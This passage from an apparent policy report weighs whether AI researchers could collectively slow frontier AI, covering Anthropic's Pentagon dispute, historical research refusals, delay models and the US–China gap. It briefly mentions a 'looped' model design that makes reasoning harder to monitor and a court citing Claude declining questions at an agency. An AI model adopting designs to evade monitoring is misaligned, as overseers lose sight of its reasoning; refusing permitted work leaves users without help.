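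Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a Washington appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the law behind it does not require a supplier to be hostile, and that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that Claude might refuse a task during an operation. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court cited as evidence questions that Claude had declined to answer at one agency.

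On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant a rehearing. A former CIA director and other former national security officials have supported Anthropic, but they no longer hold office and cannot restore a contract.

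Losing the Pentagon as a customer did not cripple Anthropic, whose other customers already wanted more computing power than it could supply. Its researchers may have prolonged the dispute, since Curi reports that they complicated the company's later attempts to reach a deal. This suggests that staff can help keep their employer to a refusal it has already made, which is easier than forcing an unwilling employer to refuse.

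### Comparing the cases

| Refused work | Who could still do it | What they had or lacked | Delay | Powerful backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing fission results, spring 1939 | Joliot-Curie's group in Paris | Had the skill, equipment and results | A few weeks at Columbia, none in Paris | Few; the French money and journals were free of the pact |
| Publishing fission results, from 1940 | Physicists in Germany and elsewhere | Had skill, lacked the American carbon measurement | Unknown, possibly large for Germany | American journal editors |
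| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Biologists who disagreed | Had the skill, shared the same funders and journals | About seven months | National Academy of Sciences; the main funder later |
| Google's part of Maven, 2018 | Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir and smaller firms | Had similar or adequate technology | No clear interruption | Google's managers, but not the buyer |
| Two military uses of Claude, 2026 | OpenAI and seven other companies | Had models or computing, lacked full integration with classified systems | Hours for an agreement, months for a working replacement | Anthropic's managers and one court, but not the buyer |

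A refusal may hold when a small community and its funders support it, and fail when a buyer can go to another supplier. The contract cases fit this pattern well. The Pentagon had the money, wanted the work done and could choose among several companies. Employees persuaded Google to leave Maven, but they had no influence over Palantir's managers or the Pentagon's budget.

The scientific cases fit less well. The community was very small in the spring of 1939, yet one group was enough to break the pact. In 1940 the secrecy held without government money or orders, because editors controlled what the journals printed and the war had changed physicists' minds. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The biologists' pause came closest to having both kinds of support, but it began with an appeal from scientists, and the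 funder's rules came later.

How much people lost by complying may explain as much as the backing. Berg asked biologists to put off a few kinds of experiment for some months while they carried on with the rest of their research. Breit promised physicists that he would eventually publish their papers with the original dates, so that they would still get credit for being first. Szilard had gone further and suggested extra pay for young physicists who held back papers, because they had not yet made their names. Joliot-Curie's group, by contrast, expected to lose priority and funding. Researchers who refused to build frontier models would also lose money, and nobody has promised to compensate them.

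Four cases, counting the two attempts at secrecy separately, are too few to establish a rule, or to separate the effect of a community's size from the effects of its funders' support, its distance from commerce or the pressure of a war. They are also cases that people remember, and some refusals must have failed without anybody writing about them. Other examples, such as the physicists' boycott of missile defence research in the 1980s, might support a different conclusion.

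### A contract and the frontier

The two military cases probably overstate how easily other companies would take up refused frontier research. A buyer needs a model good enough for the task, while the frontier advances only when somebody builds a model better than all earlier ones. Of the eight companies that signed with the Pentagon, only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, run frontier labs. The others sell chips or cloud computing, or build less advanced models.

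Suppose five labs are 0, 2, 5, 8 and 11 months behind the leader, and a contract calls for a model no more than a year behind. If the two most advanced labs refuse, the buyer can hire any of the other three immediately, but the frontier won't advance until the third lab catches up, which takes five months at its usual pace. If the third lab refuses too, the delay grows to eight months, and the buyer still has two suppliers. So three labs can slow the frontier, but blocking the contract takes all five. Chinese labs would shorten the delay if they were ahead of the labs that hadn't refused.

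The example assumes that the remaining labs neither speed up nor hire the refusers' colleagues. Maven and the Claude dispute suggest that funders would press them to do both. The Pentagon was the buyer in those cases. In frontier AI development, the pressure would come from investors and paying customers, who could move their money to whichever lab kept working.

A collective refusal would also lack a gatekeeper like the journals Breit turned to in 1940. Labs do not need a journal's approval to use a discovery, and no single funder supports them all. They all need compute, so the nearest equivalent would be the few companies that make the chips and run the data centres. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle could slow a lab by declining to supply it, but they profit when labs buy more, and all four signed agreements with the Pentagon after Anthropic refused.

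## Would a refusal slow the most cautious labs first?

The researchers most willing to join a refusal probably cluster at a few companies, because people who fear that AI could escape human control tend to seek jobs at labs they think take the danger seriously. A refusal would then remove the most researchers from those labs and the fewest from competitors whose staff worry less, and the competitors might take the lead. This selection argument goes further than "someone else will do it", because it implies that the people who do it would be less cautious.

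A commenter on the LessWrong post *Do you work at an AI lab please quit* applied the argument to a single researcher. The commenter thought AI more likely than not to kill everyone, but still advised worried staff to stay. If they quit, the commenter argued, the lab would replace them with people nearly as good at making models more capable who cared far less about the danger. Fewer staff would then want a pause when the time came to press managers for one.

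Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers are worried and half of those 300 resign. If the lab hires 150 replacements from a field in which one person in ten is worried, it ends up with 165 worried researchers instead of 300. That is a real loss unless AI agents take over most of the work first. The loss would also be smaller in a strike, since strikers keep their jobs.

### Where the worried researchers are

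Several job moves fit the premise. Jan Leike went to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. So did Jacob Coxon, who thought Anthropic was more cautious, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Joe Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he left the grant-maker to help design Claude's character. Buteau and Bagiński write in *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that many people who fear extinction join labs to work on safety even though they would prefer a ban to the current race.

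A lab's reputation can change, and the worried researchers may move with it. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin, a critic of Anthropic, says that OpenAI once attracted talent through its non-profit structure and that Anthropic now does so through its public statements. Some people go the other way. Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, mentions Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risk and left Anthropic for OpenAI.

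Counting the July letter's signatories by employer would test the premise, but the letter's website gives no totals by company. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,171 signatories at launch, and the site displays 20 of them first. Eight of the 20 work at Anthropic, four at OpenAI or its foundation, four at Google, three at Meta and one at Thinking Machines. Anthropic's 40% is weak evidence for the selection argument, because most of the 20 are founders, chief scientists or other prominent people, who are a poor guide to the rest. Even in a random sample of 20, eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about a fifth to almost two thirds.

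Signing the letter is also a much weaker commitment than being ready to stop work. The signatories asked the US government to support developing tools for slowing AI, and Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign without believing it was time to slow down. Employees risked little by signing. Two of the managers whom a refusal would be meant to pressure, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed too, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

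Resignations are closer to a refusal. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* names six researchers who left over safety. Three worked at OpenAI (Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Steve Adler), two at Anthropic (Coxon and Mrinank Sharma) and one at Google (Geoffrey Hinton). Six people are too few to rank the labs, but their departures suggest a weakness in the selection argument. A worried researcher who trusts her managers has more reason to stay than one who doesn't, so a cautious lab may employ the most worried people and still lose fewer of them. Google DeepMind's staff have come closest to a strike, in a dispute that began over military contracts.

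### What an uneven refusal does to the lead

Suppose three imaginary labs, Alder, Birch and Cedar, score 100, 98 and 95 on a capability index and each gain 15 points a year. For one year, 40% of effective labour refuses at Alder, the most cautious lab, 10% refuses at Birch, and none refuses at Cedar. In the formula for research speed, with labour's weight at 0.4 and an elasticity of 1, Alder falls to 0.6^0.4, or 0.82, of its normal speed, and Birch to 0.9^0.4, or 0.96.

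| Lab | Score at the start | Labour that refuses | Research speed | Score after a year | Score without a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 100 | 40% | 0.82 | 112.2 | 115 |
| Birch | 98 | 10% | 0.96 | 112.4 | 113 |
| Cedar | 95 | 0% | 1 | 110 | 110 |

The best model at the end of the year scores 112.4 instead of 115, so the frontier is about two months behind where it would have been. Birch has also taken the lead from Alder.

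If the three labs are the same size and the same amount of labour refuses, but evenly across them, each lab loses a sixth of its labour. Alder then stays in front with 113.9, and the frontier is delayed by less than a month. An uneven refusal slows the frontier more because it falls mainly on the lab that sets the records, which is also why that lab loses its lead. The uneven refusal is therefore better for someone who only wants delay, but not for someone who mainly wants Alder in front.

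The change of leader is less certain than the delay. Birch passes Alder only in the twelfth month and ends the year about four days' progress ahead. The example also assumes that all progress comes from research. If larger training runs supply half of it and continue on schedule, Alder finishes the year at 113.6 and Birch at 112.7, the frontier is only about one month late, and Birch needs 22 months to overtake Alder.

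Alder could lose ground faster than this in practice. Rodriguez argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and the best researchers to its rivals, and the formula doesn't include these losses.

Whether a two-month delay is worth giving up Alder's lead depends on how much safer the world is with Alder ahead of Birch. Suppose Alder's lead makes a catastrophe two percentage points less likely. The refusal would then be worthwhile only if each month of delay reduced the chance of catastrophe by at least about one point, but nobody has measured either effect.

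People usually have Anthropic in mind as Alder, and its critics disagree about how much safer it is than other labs. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but grants that its models misbehave less than OpenAI's and that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. Wiblin criticises Anthropic for circulating a draft law under which the US government could halt a training run only by proving to a judge that a disaster was imminent, and any such order would expire after 45 days. If Anthropic is only slightly safer than its rivals, it matters less that a refusal could make it lose the lead.

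### The cap on delay

If everyone at Alder and Birch stops work, the delay is at most the time Cedar needs to catch up:

delay = the smaller of T and G/g

where T is the length of the stoppage, G is the gap in points between the leader and the best non-participating lab, and g is the number of points that lab gains each month. Cedar is five points behind and gains 1.25 a month, so the cap is four months. A partial refusal at Alder and Birch cannot exceed this cap either, because the frontier can never be lower than Cedar's score.

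The cap also depends on whose staff stop. If only Birch's staff stop, the frontier isn't delayed, because Alder still sets the records. If only Alder's staff stop, the delay is at most 1.6 months, the time Birch needs to gain two points. If both stop, the delay can reach four months.

The cap holds only if Cedar keeps its pace, but Cedar may depend on the leaders' advances. It may adopt methods that Alder and Birch proved, train its models on the outputs of theirs, or hire their staff. Suppose it could gain only nine points a year by itself. It would take almost seven months to reach 100, and the frontier would then advance at nine points a year instead of 15. The delay would be almost nine months at the end of the first year and would keep growing. Other labs quickly copied OpenAI's reasoning models, which shows that such dependence is real. However, Cedar could keep learning from the leaders'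 existing models for a while, so it might not slow down until late in the stoppage.

Cedar could also speed up if the leaders' customers and investors moved to it. If its pace rose to 18 points a year, the frontier would be only 1.6 months behind schedule after a year.

If only Anthropic's staff had refused in November 2026, the maximum delay would have been close to zero, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had just matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. If OpenAI's staff refused too, the maximum delay would depend on the best model from any other lab. Meta's best model was about six months behind the record in August, so the delay could hardly exceed six months unless Meta's staff also refused. Any closer lab that kept working, in America or China, would shorten the maximum delay further.

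### The dispute over stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026 this question divided people who agreed that AI was dangerous. Scott Alexander's post *Against SURA* argued against a position called "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". By his definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its supporters think that a cautious company must stop even if its rivals carry on, that its employees should quit whether they work on capabilities or safety, and that a cautious country should restrict AI even if others do not. Alexander objects that they have no plan for a race that continues anyway.

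Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a pause that governments and companies all accept. He thinks it will probably fail, and that many good futures depend on a fallback, Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Companies that are serious about alignment, the problem of making AI act on human values, race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously capable, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before anyone else catches up.

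Quitting weakens the labs that Plan C needs to be ahead, and it uses up their lead early. Alder can stop for 1.6 months before Birch catches up. If it uses that time now, it won't have it later unless it pulls ahead again. Alexander wants to save the time for the most dangerous moment, when safety researchers could study the dangerous system itself.

Saving a lead makes sense only if the lab will have one. CA23 argues that Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead to use. Leads on the index are also short, with a median of about seven weeks. But short leads don't support stopping alone either, because a refusal at one lab could delay the frontier by those few weeks at most.

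Mowshowitz accepts that people should prepare for Plan A to fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He mainly replies that Alexander judges resignations by what would happen if every cautious researcher left. Mowshowitz thinks that would ruin Plan C, but that the effect of a few more departures is unclear. He expects reasonable forms of SURA, if anything, to help even Plan C. He thinks that people who quit and raise the alarm are effective, and that advancing capabilities uses up time that safety work needs under either plan.

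The example supports him on the size of the harm. If 1% of Alder's labour resigned, Alder would lose about a day and a half of progress in a year. Anyone who thinks a single resignation is too small to slow AI should also think it too small to make a cautious lab lose its lead.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a version in which a lab stops its frontier training runs, moves staff to alignment and products, and resumes if its pause does not lead others to stop. Alder could do this for almost seven weeks and still be ahead of Birch. Alder's staff could set the same condition by announcing that they would return on a fixed date unless Birch's staff joined them.

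The pact Alexander proposed between staff at OpenAI and Anthropic is also conditional. He opposes stopping alone but not refusing together. Irving doubts that companies would accept a conditional pause more easily than a simple one, because they would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals had stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

Both sides of the moral dispute have argued by analogy. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's comparison of SURA to telling good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil. Pace instead compares the cautious lab to a militia in Mexico that plans to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards. Which comparison fits depends on whether a careful lab could control a superhuman system. If it probably could, it matters a great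 deal who builds one first, but if it probably couldn't, its system would be about as dangerous as a careless lab's.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had already acted on the selection argument as a company. In February 2026 it removed from its safety policy a pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks. According to The Straits Times, it argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe overall. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces a critic's list of complaints that includes a later remark by the company, "you can't do safety from second place". Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's safety framework has similarly allowed it, since 2025, to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

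Amodei answered the critic by listing choices that had lost Anthropic money or influence, including delaying its Mythos model, resisting the Pentagon and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These choices show that the company will sometimes accept losses for safety, but none of them involved giving up the lead. OpenAI's halt in August is a better test of whether a lab can stop without falling behind. It suspended training of its latest models for two weeks and still matched Anthropic's best model in November. But two weeks of progress is only about half a point on the index, so the effect of a longer halt is hard to predict from this one.

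Coxon, who had worked on pre-training at the two companies for three years, attacked this reasoning when he resigned in September. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Outlook Business reports that he also asked other lab researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

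Alberto objects that the argument helps create the race it describes. If Anthropic speeds up because it distrusts OpenAI, OpenAI has more reason to speed up, and so does everyone behind them. He sees the same pattern in the companies' origins, with OpenAI founded to stop DeepMind from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and xAI to stop Anthropic.

Vitalik makes a related objection, that people should judge a plan by what would happen if everyone acted on it. Only one lab can be the most cautious, but staff at several may believe that theirs is. If they all stay and race, no lab gets the long lead that Plan C requires. Advice to stay could be right for staff at the most cautious lab and still do harm if everyone follows it.

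None of this shows that Anthropic would make the world safer by stopping alone. Coxon believes that no company can build superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, and Amodei has also called for a coordinated slowdown. They disagree about what a researcher should do until one begins.

That overlap makes a cautious lab the easiest one to persuade. Wiblin attributes much of the success of public and staff pressure on AI companies to the many people inside them who want to do the right thing. If Anthropic's staff asked it to join a pause that its chief executive already supports, the cost of the demand, C in the inequality C < p × H, would be close to zero. But Anthropic can commit only itself. A refusal there could win a promise to pause if OpenAI and Google did, and staff at those companies would still need to press for the same promise.

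### When safety researchers leave

Alexander's definition of SURA has safety researchers quitting along with everyone else, but losing them has a very different effect from losing capabilities staff. If 40% of Alder's capabilities staff refuse and its safety staff keep working, its models improve at 0.82 of their old speed while safety research continues at full speed. Alder then does about 23% more safety work for every point it gains. If 40% of its safety staff refuse instead, safety research slows to 0.82 of its old speed by the same formula, Alder does 18% less safety work per point, and the frontier moves as fast as before.

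The worried researchers at a cautious lab probably include many of its safety staff. If so, a refusal by 40% of Alder's researchers would remove less than 40% of the labour that improves its models. The delay would be shorter than in the example, and the lab would lose a much larger share of its safety work.

AI agents may also be worse at filling these gaps. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, notes that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. But safety and capabilities work overlap in places. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so losing the people who do this could delay a lab's next product.

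Refusers could avoid much of the problem by doing only safety work, as the pledge proposal allows. Suppose Alder has 90 capabilities researchers and ten safety researchers, and 36 of the 90 switch to safety work. Capabilities research slows as much as if the 36 had stopped working. The safety team grows from ten people to 46 and, with the same compute, works about 1.8 times as fast once the newcomers have learned the work. Managers would have to let them switch, and a company that already employs safety researchers by choice is more likely to agree than one that doesn't.

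## Would Chinese labs take the lead?

Staff at Chinese labs are probably the least likely to join a refusal, so many opponents of a slowdown argue that China would take the lead if American researchers stopped work. To take the lead, a Chinese lab would have to close the whole gap with the best American model. It could do the particular work that Americans refused while still behind, as long as it had enough skill and chips for that project.

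### How far behind they are

Every model that has set the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 came from an American company. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Those figures stop around the end of 2025. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points. In April the leading open model was Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The comparison leaves out closed Chinese models, but this made little difference in April, because Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored lower than K2.6.

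A four-month lag does not fit well with an eight-point gap, because at 14 points a year the top score takes almost seven months to rise by eight. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains that the lag depends on which American model is used for comparison. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro of October 2025 and Google's higher-scoring Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025. It was about six and a half months behind GPT-5 Pro and five months behind Gemini 3 Pro. Fitting smooth trend lines avoids having to choose a model but can hide a sudden jump.

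Other tests are narrower. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model at cyber tasks, scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in April the US government's AI testing centre judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind the frontier, but that was one company's model. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Axios suggested that this lead might have collapsed. K3 had beaten Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a ranking based on users' votes. Such votes measure which answers people prefer more than whether a model can finish a long task.

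The smallest estimates of the US–China gap are percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference in performance at 6% in June, down from 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A percentage difference in test scores does not show how many months behind a lab is. For example, GPT-5.5 scored only about 5% higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, though OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart.

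The gap looks wider on tests whose answers are secret. In October Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60% of the score came from tests that are private or have hidden answers. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that the gap between the leader and the best open model grew from three points on the old version to 12 on the new one. Some Chinese scores had probably benefited from training on public test questions, but the new index also gives more weight to long practical tasks, which may have widened the gap too.

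By late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the gap could reach nine months. Alibaba's new Qwen4 Max scored below Kimi. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue.

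All these comparisons use public release dates, so they miss unreleased models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese labs tend to release quickly. Most estimates given in months put the lead between four and nine, and seven is a reasonable middle figure.

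### How long a refusal would have to last

The table shows how many months Chinese labs would take to catch up if the same share of effective labour refused at every American lab, Chinese labs kept their normal pace, and all progress came from research. The figures use a labour weight of 0.4 and an elasticity of 1.

| Gap at the start | 30% refuses | 50% refuses | 90% refuses | Everyone refuses |
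|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 30 | 17 | 7 | 4 |
| 7 months | 53 | 29 | 12 | 7 |
| 9 months | 68 | 37 | 15 | 9 |

A six-month refusal by 30% of the labour would shrink a seven-month American lead to a little over six months, and a refusal by 90% would shrink it to about three and a half. At 90%, the refusal would have to last nearly a year to give Chinese labs the lead, and longer if American labs kept enlarging their training runs on schedule. If the American lead were only four months, a 90% refusal would erase it in less than seven months, so the uncertainty about the gap matters most for the largest refusals.

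Meta or xAI might overtake the refusing labs before any Chinese lab did. Meta's best model was about six months behind the record in August, and xAI has been at a similar distance. The French lab Mistral is probably too far behind to matter, since its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini had eight months earlier. If staff at Meta and xAI joined a refusal at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the maximum delay would rise from about six months to about seven. After that, only Chinese participation could raise it much further.

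### Chips and people

The table assumes that Chinese labs can keep up their pace, but they depend heavily on American hardware. ChinaTalk reports that the leading American labs have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and the country cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* projects that American chips will supply about two thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027.

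Chinese companies get these chips in several ways. They have bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits, and smugglers have moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. The largest source is rented chips, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months.

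On 19 November 2026 the United States began to close that route. Data centres abroad now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Operators that already provided such services have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the full effect will probably not appear before 2027. Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases and expects 12 or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely. DeepSeek is less exposed because it is trying to move to Huawei's chips.

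If the rule works, it could offset much of the lead that American labs would lose in a refusal. Delaying Moonshot's next model by six months would equal about seven points at the frontier's usual pace, while a six-month refusal by 90% of American labour would set American labs back 3.6 months. The comparison is rough, because Moonshot's estimate is for the worst case and other Chinese companies own more chips.

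Chinese labs have less trouble finding researchers. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that a growing number stay there to work. Zegart and Johnston found that most of DeepSeek's researchers had never left the country, which suggests that its research does not depend on scientists returning from America. The state also tries to keep top researchers at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

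An American refusal could nevertheless send people to Chinese labs. The pledge proposal *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* points out that most foreign-educated AI talent in the United States studied in China or India. If a Chinese researcher lost her job and could not find another visa sponsor in time, a lab in Beijing or Hangzhou might be her best offer, and she would take her tacit knowledge with her. Mass resignations and dismissals carry this risk, which a strike mostly avoids if people keep their jobs.

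### Would the followers slow too?

Chinese labs also learn from the models they are trying to catch up with. The best-known method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a more capable model's answers. ChinaTalk uses the broader term "drafting", from the cycling practice of riding behind another cyclist to save effort. A lab a few months behind can also use methods that the leaders have already shown to work, and buy the leaders' training data after it becomes cheap.

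The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that on past trends a sixteenfold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each doubling. It also estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of that lead for the Chinese labs, as much as they would gain from four times as many chips. The remaining lead of about 6.5 months is close to the measured gap, but this agreement is less impressive than it looks because the estimate rests on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments.

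If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy. They could keep learning from existing American models for some months, but would learn less as they caught up. After that, they would depend on their own research and a sixteenth of the compute. If they could manage only half their present speed alone, they would take the lead seven to 14 months after a total American stoppage.

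The follower argument is stronger against a small refusal. If 30% of American labour refused, the leaders would still move at 87% of their old speed, and Chinese labs would close the gap only if they kept more than 87% of theirs. If they slowed as much as the leaders did, the gap would stay the same however long the refusal lasted.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder, which offers a partial test. Both now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its measures had cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. Z.ai then missed its November date for GLM-5.5. One unnamed source told Reuters that such safeguards were part of the reason, and another said they had slowed Moonshot. If the sources are right, Chinese labs do slow down when they can learn less from the leaders. But GLM-5.5 is also very large, with about three trillion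 parameters, and large projects often run late for other reasons.

Reuters reports that Moonshot has already begun distilling Google's and Meta's models. A refusal limited to OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore leave Chinese labs with other American models to learn from. A refusal that included the people who detect distillation could even make copying easier.

Chinese labs do more and more research of their own, which weakens the follower argument. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that China's practice of releasing models openly lets its labs innovate close to the frontier despite their shortage of chips. Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to original changes to its architecture. Z.ai claims that a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. OpenAI kept its method for building reasoning models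 secret, but DeepSeek published one four months after OpenAI released its first such models.

ChinaTalk replies that labs with few chips are unlikely to find better methods faster than labs with many, because they can run fewer experiments, and that American labs also adopt Chinese discoveries. This is persuasive about who innovates more, but Chinese labs could catch up during a large refusal without out-researching a normal American lab. In the table, when 90% of American labour has stopped, they need only keep more than 40% of their present speed, which labs with their record could plausibly do. ChinaTalk's argument is therefore good evidence that a modest refusal would not end the American lead, but much weaker evidence about a long, near-total one.

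### Doing the refused work

A Chinese lab could take over a particular project long before it led the field. Suppose American researchers refused to build the "looped" design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai could try it immediately, since all three experiment with new designs and wouldn't need the world's best model to do so. If the design worked and the lab released the weights, the American company could study the result and would have a new argument for ordering its own staff to build one.

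The effect of refusing to automate AI research is harder to judge, because sources disagree about how well Chinese models write software. According to ChinaTalk, China comes closest to the United States in coding by agents. Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* describes the American advantage in coding agents as large, with no sign of closing. Both views are possible because results on individual tests are mixed. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest on one of the two coding tests in Artificial Analysis' index, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on the other. Chinese labs could probably build useful research agents without American help, but having a sixteenth of the compute would limit how many they could run.

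If American AI researchers refused to work on military contracts, that work would not go to China, because the Pentagon would not hire DeepSeek to replace Google. Chinese companies may supply China's armed forces, but they could do so whether or not the Americans refused.

The physicists' attempt at secrecy failed in 1939 because one group outside the pact, which was as advanced as the others, published what the others were hiding. But a lab seven months behind can build a design that researchers elsewhere refused to work on and still not advance the frontier.

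### Could Chinese researchers join?

The pledge proposal lists Alibaba and DeepSeek among the labs whose staff should take part. The pledge would take effect only after a minimum number of staff at every listed lab had signed, so it would never start anywhere if nobody at DeepSeek dared to sign. The proposal raises the question of whether a version without Chinese researchers would still be worthwhile. Given the measured gap between Chinese labs and the leading ones, it would be worthwhile for a stoppage of up to about half a year. A pledge to stop for a year or more would need Chinese researchers to join, or some other reason to expect Chinese labs to slow down.

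The proposal notes that collective action has fewer precedents in China, where staff who refused would also risk attention from the government. Organisers would keep signatories' names confidential and publish only each lab's total until the trigger was met. But to join, researchers would have to prove where they worked. The proposal acknowledges that it has no risk-free way to check a work email address, so an organiser in California could hardly promise an Alibaba engineer that the authorities would never see the list.

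Chinese scientists and companies have made public commitments on safety, though. In March 2024, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and other Chinese scientists joined Western colleagues in Beijing to sign a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and Western companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below limits they would set themselves.

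These statements show that worry about losing control of AI is respectable in China, but not that staff would stop work. Yao is a professor, and Z.ai's promise lets its managers decide when they have reached the limit. At most, the statements suggest that a Chinese researcher could raise the danger at work without sounding disloyal.

### Talks between the two governments

Governments could coordinate between the United States and China, which lab staff probably cannot do. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its aims as sharing good practice in testing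 advanced models before release and setting up a direct channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents.

President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), the official Chinese account, says Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) says Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. The leaders promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

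These accounts describe no commitment by either country to slow down. A warning channel tells a government about an accident after it has happened, and shared testing methods don't limit anyone's pace. The testing methods would still be useful in a later agreement, since two governments that wanted to slow down together would need a common way to measure how capable a model is.

### A reason to race, or to negotiate

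David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, made the usual case against slowing down when he said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours replies that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. That makes him a poor source for this argument, but a month's lead could still be valuable.

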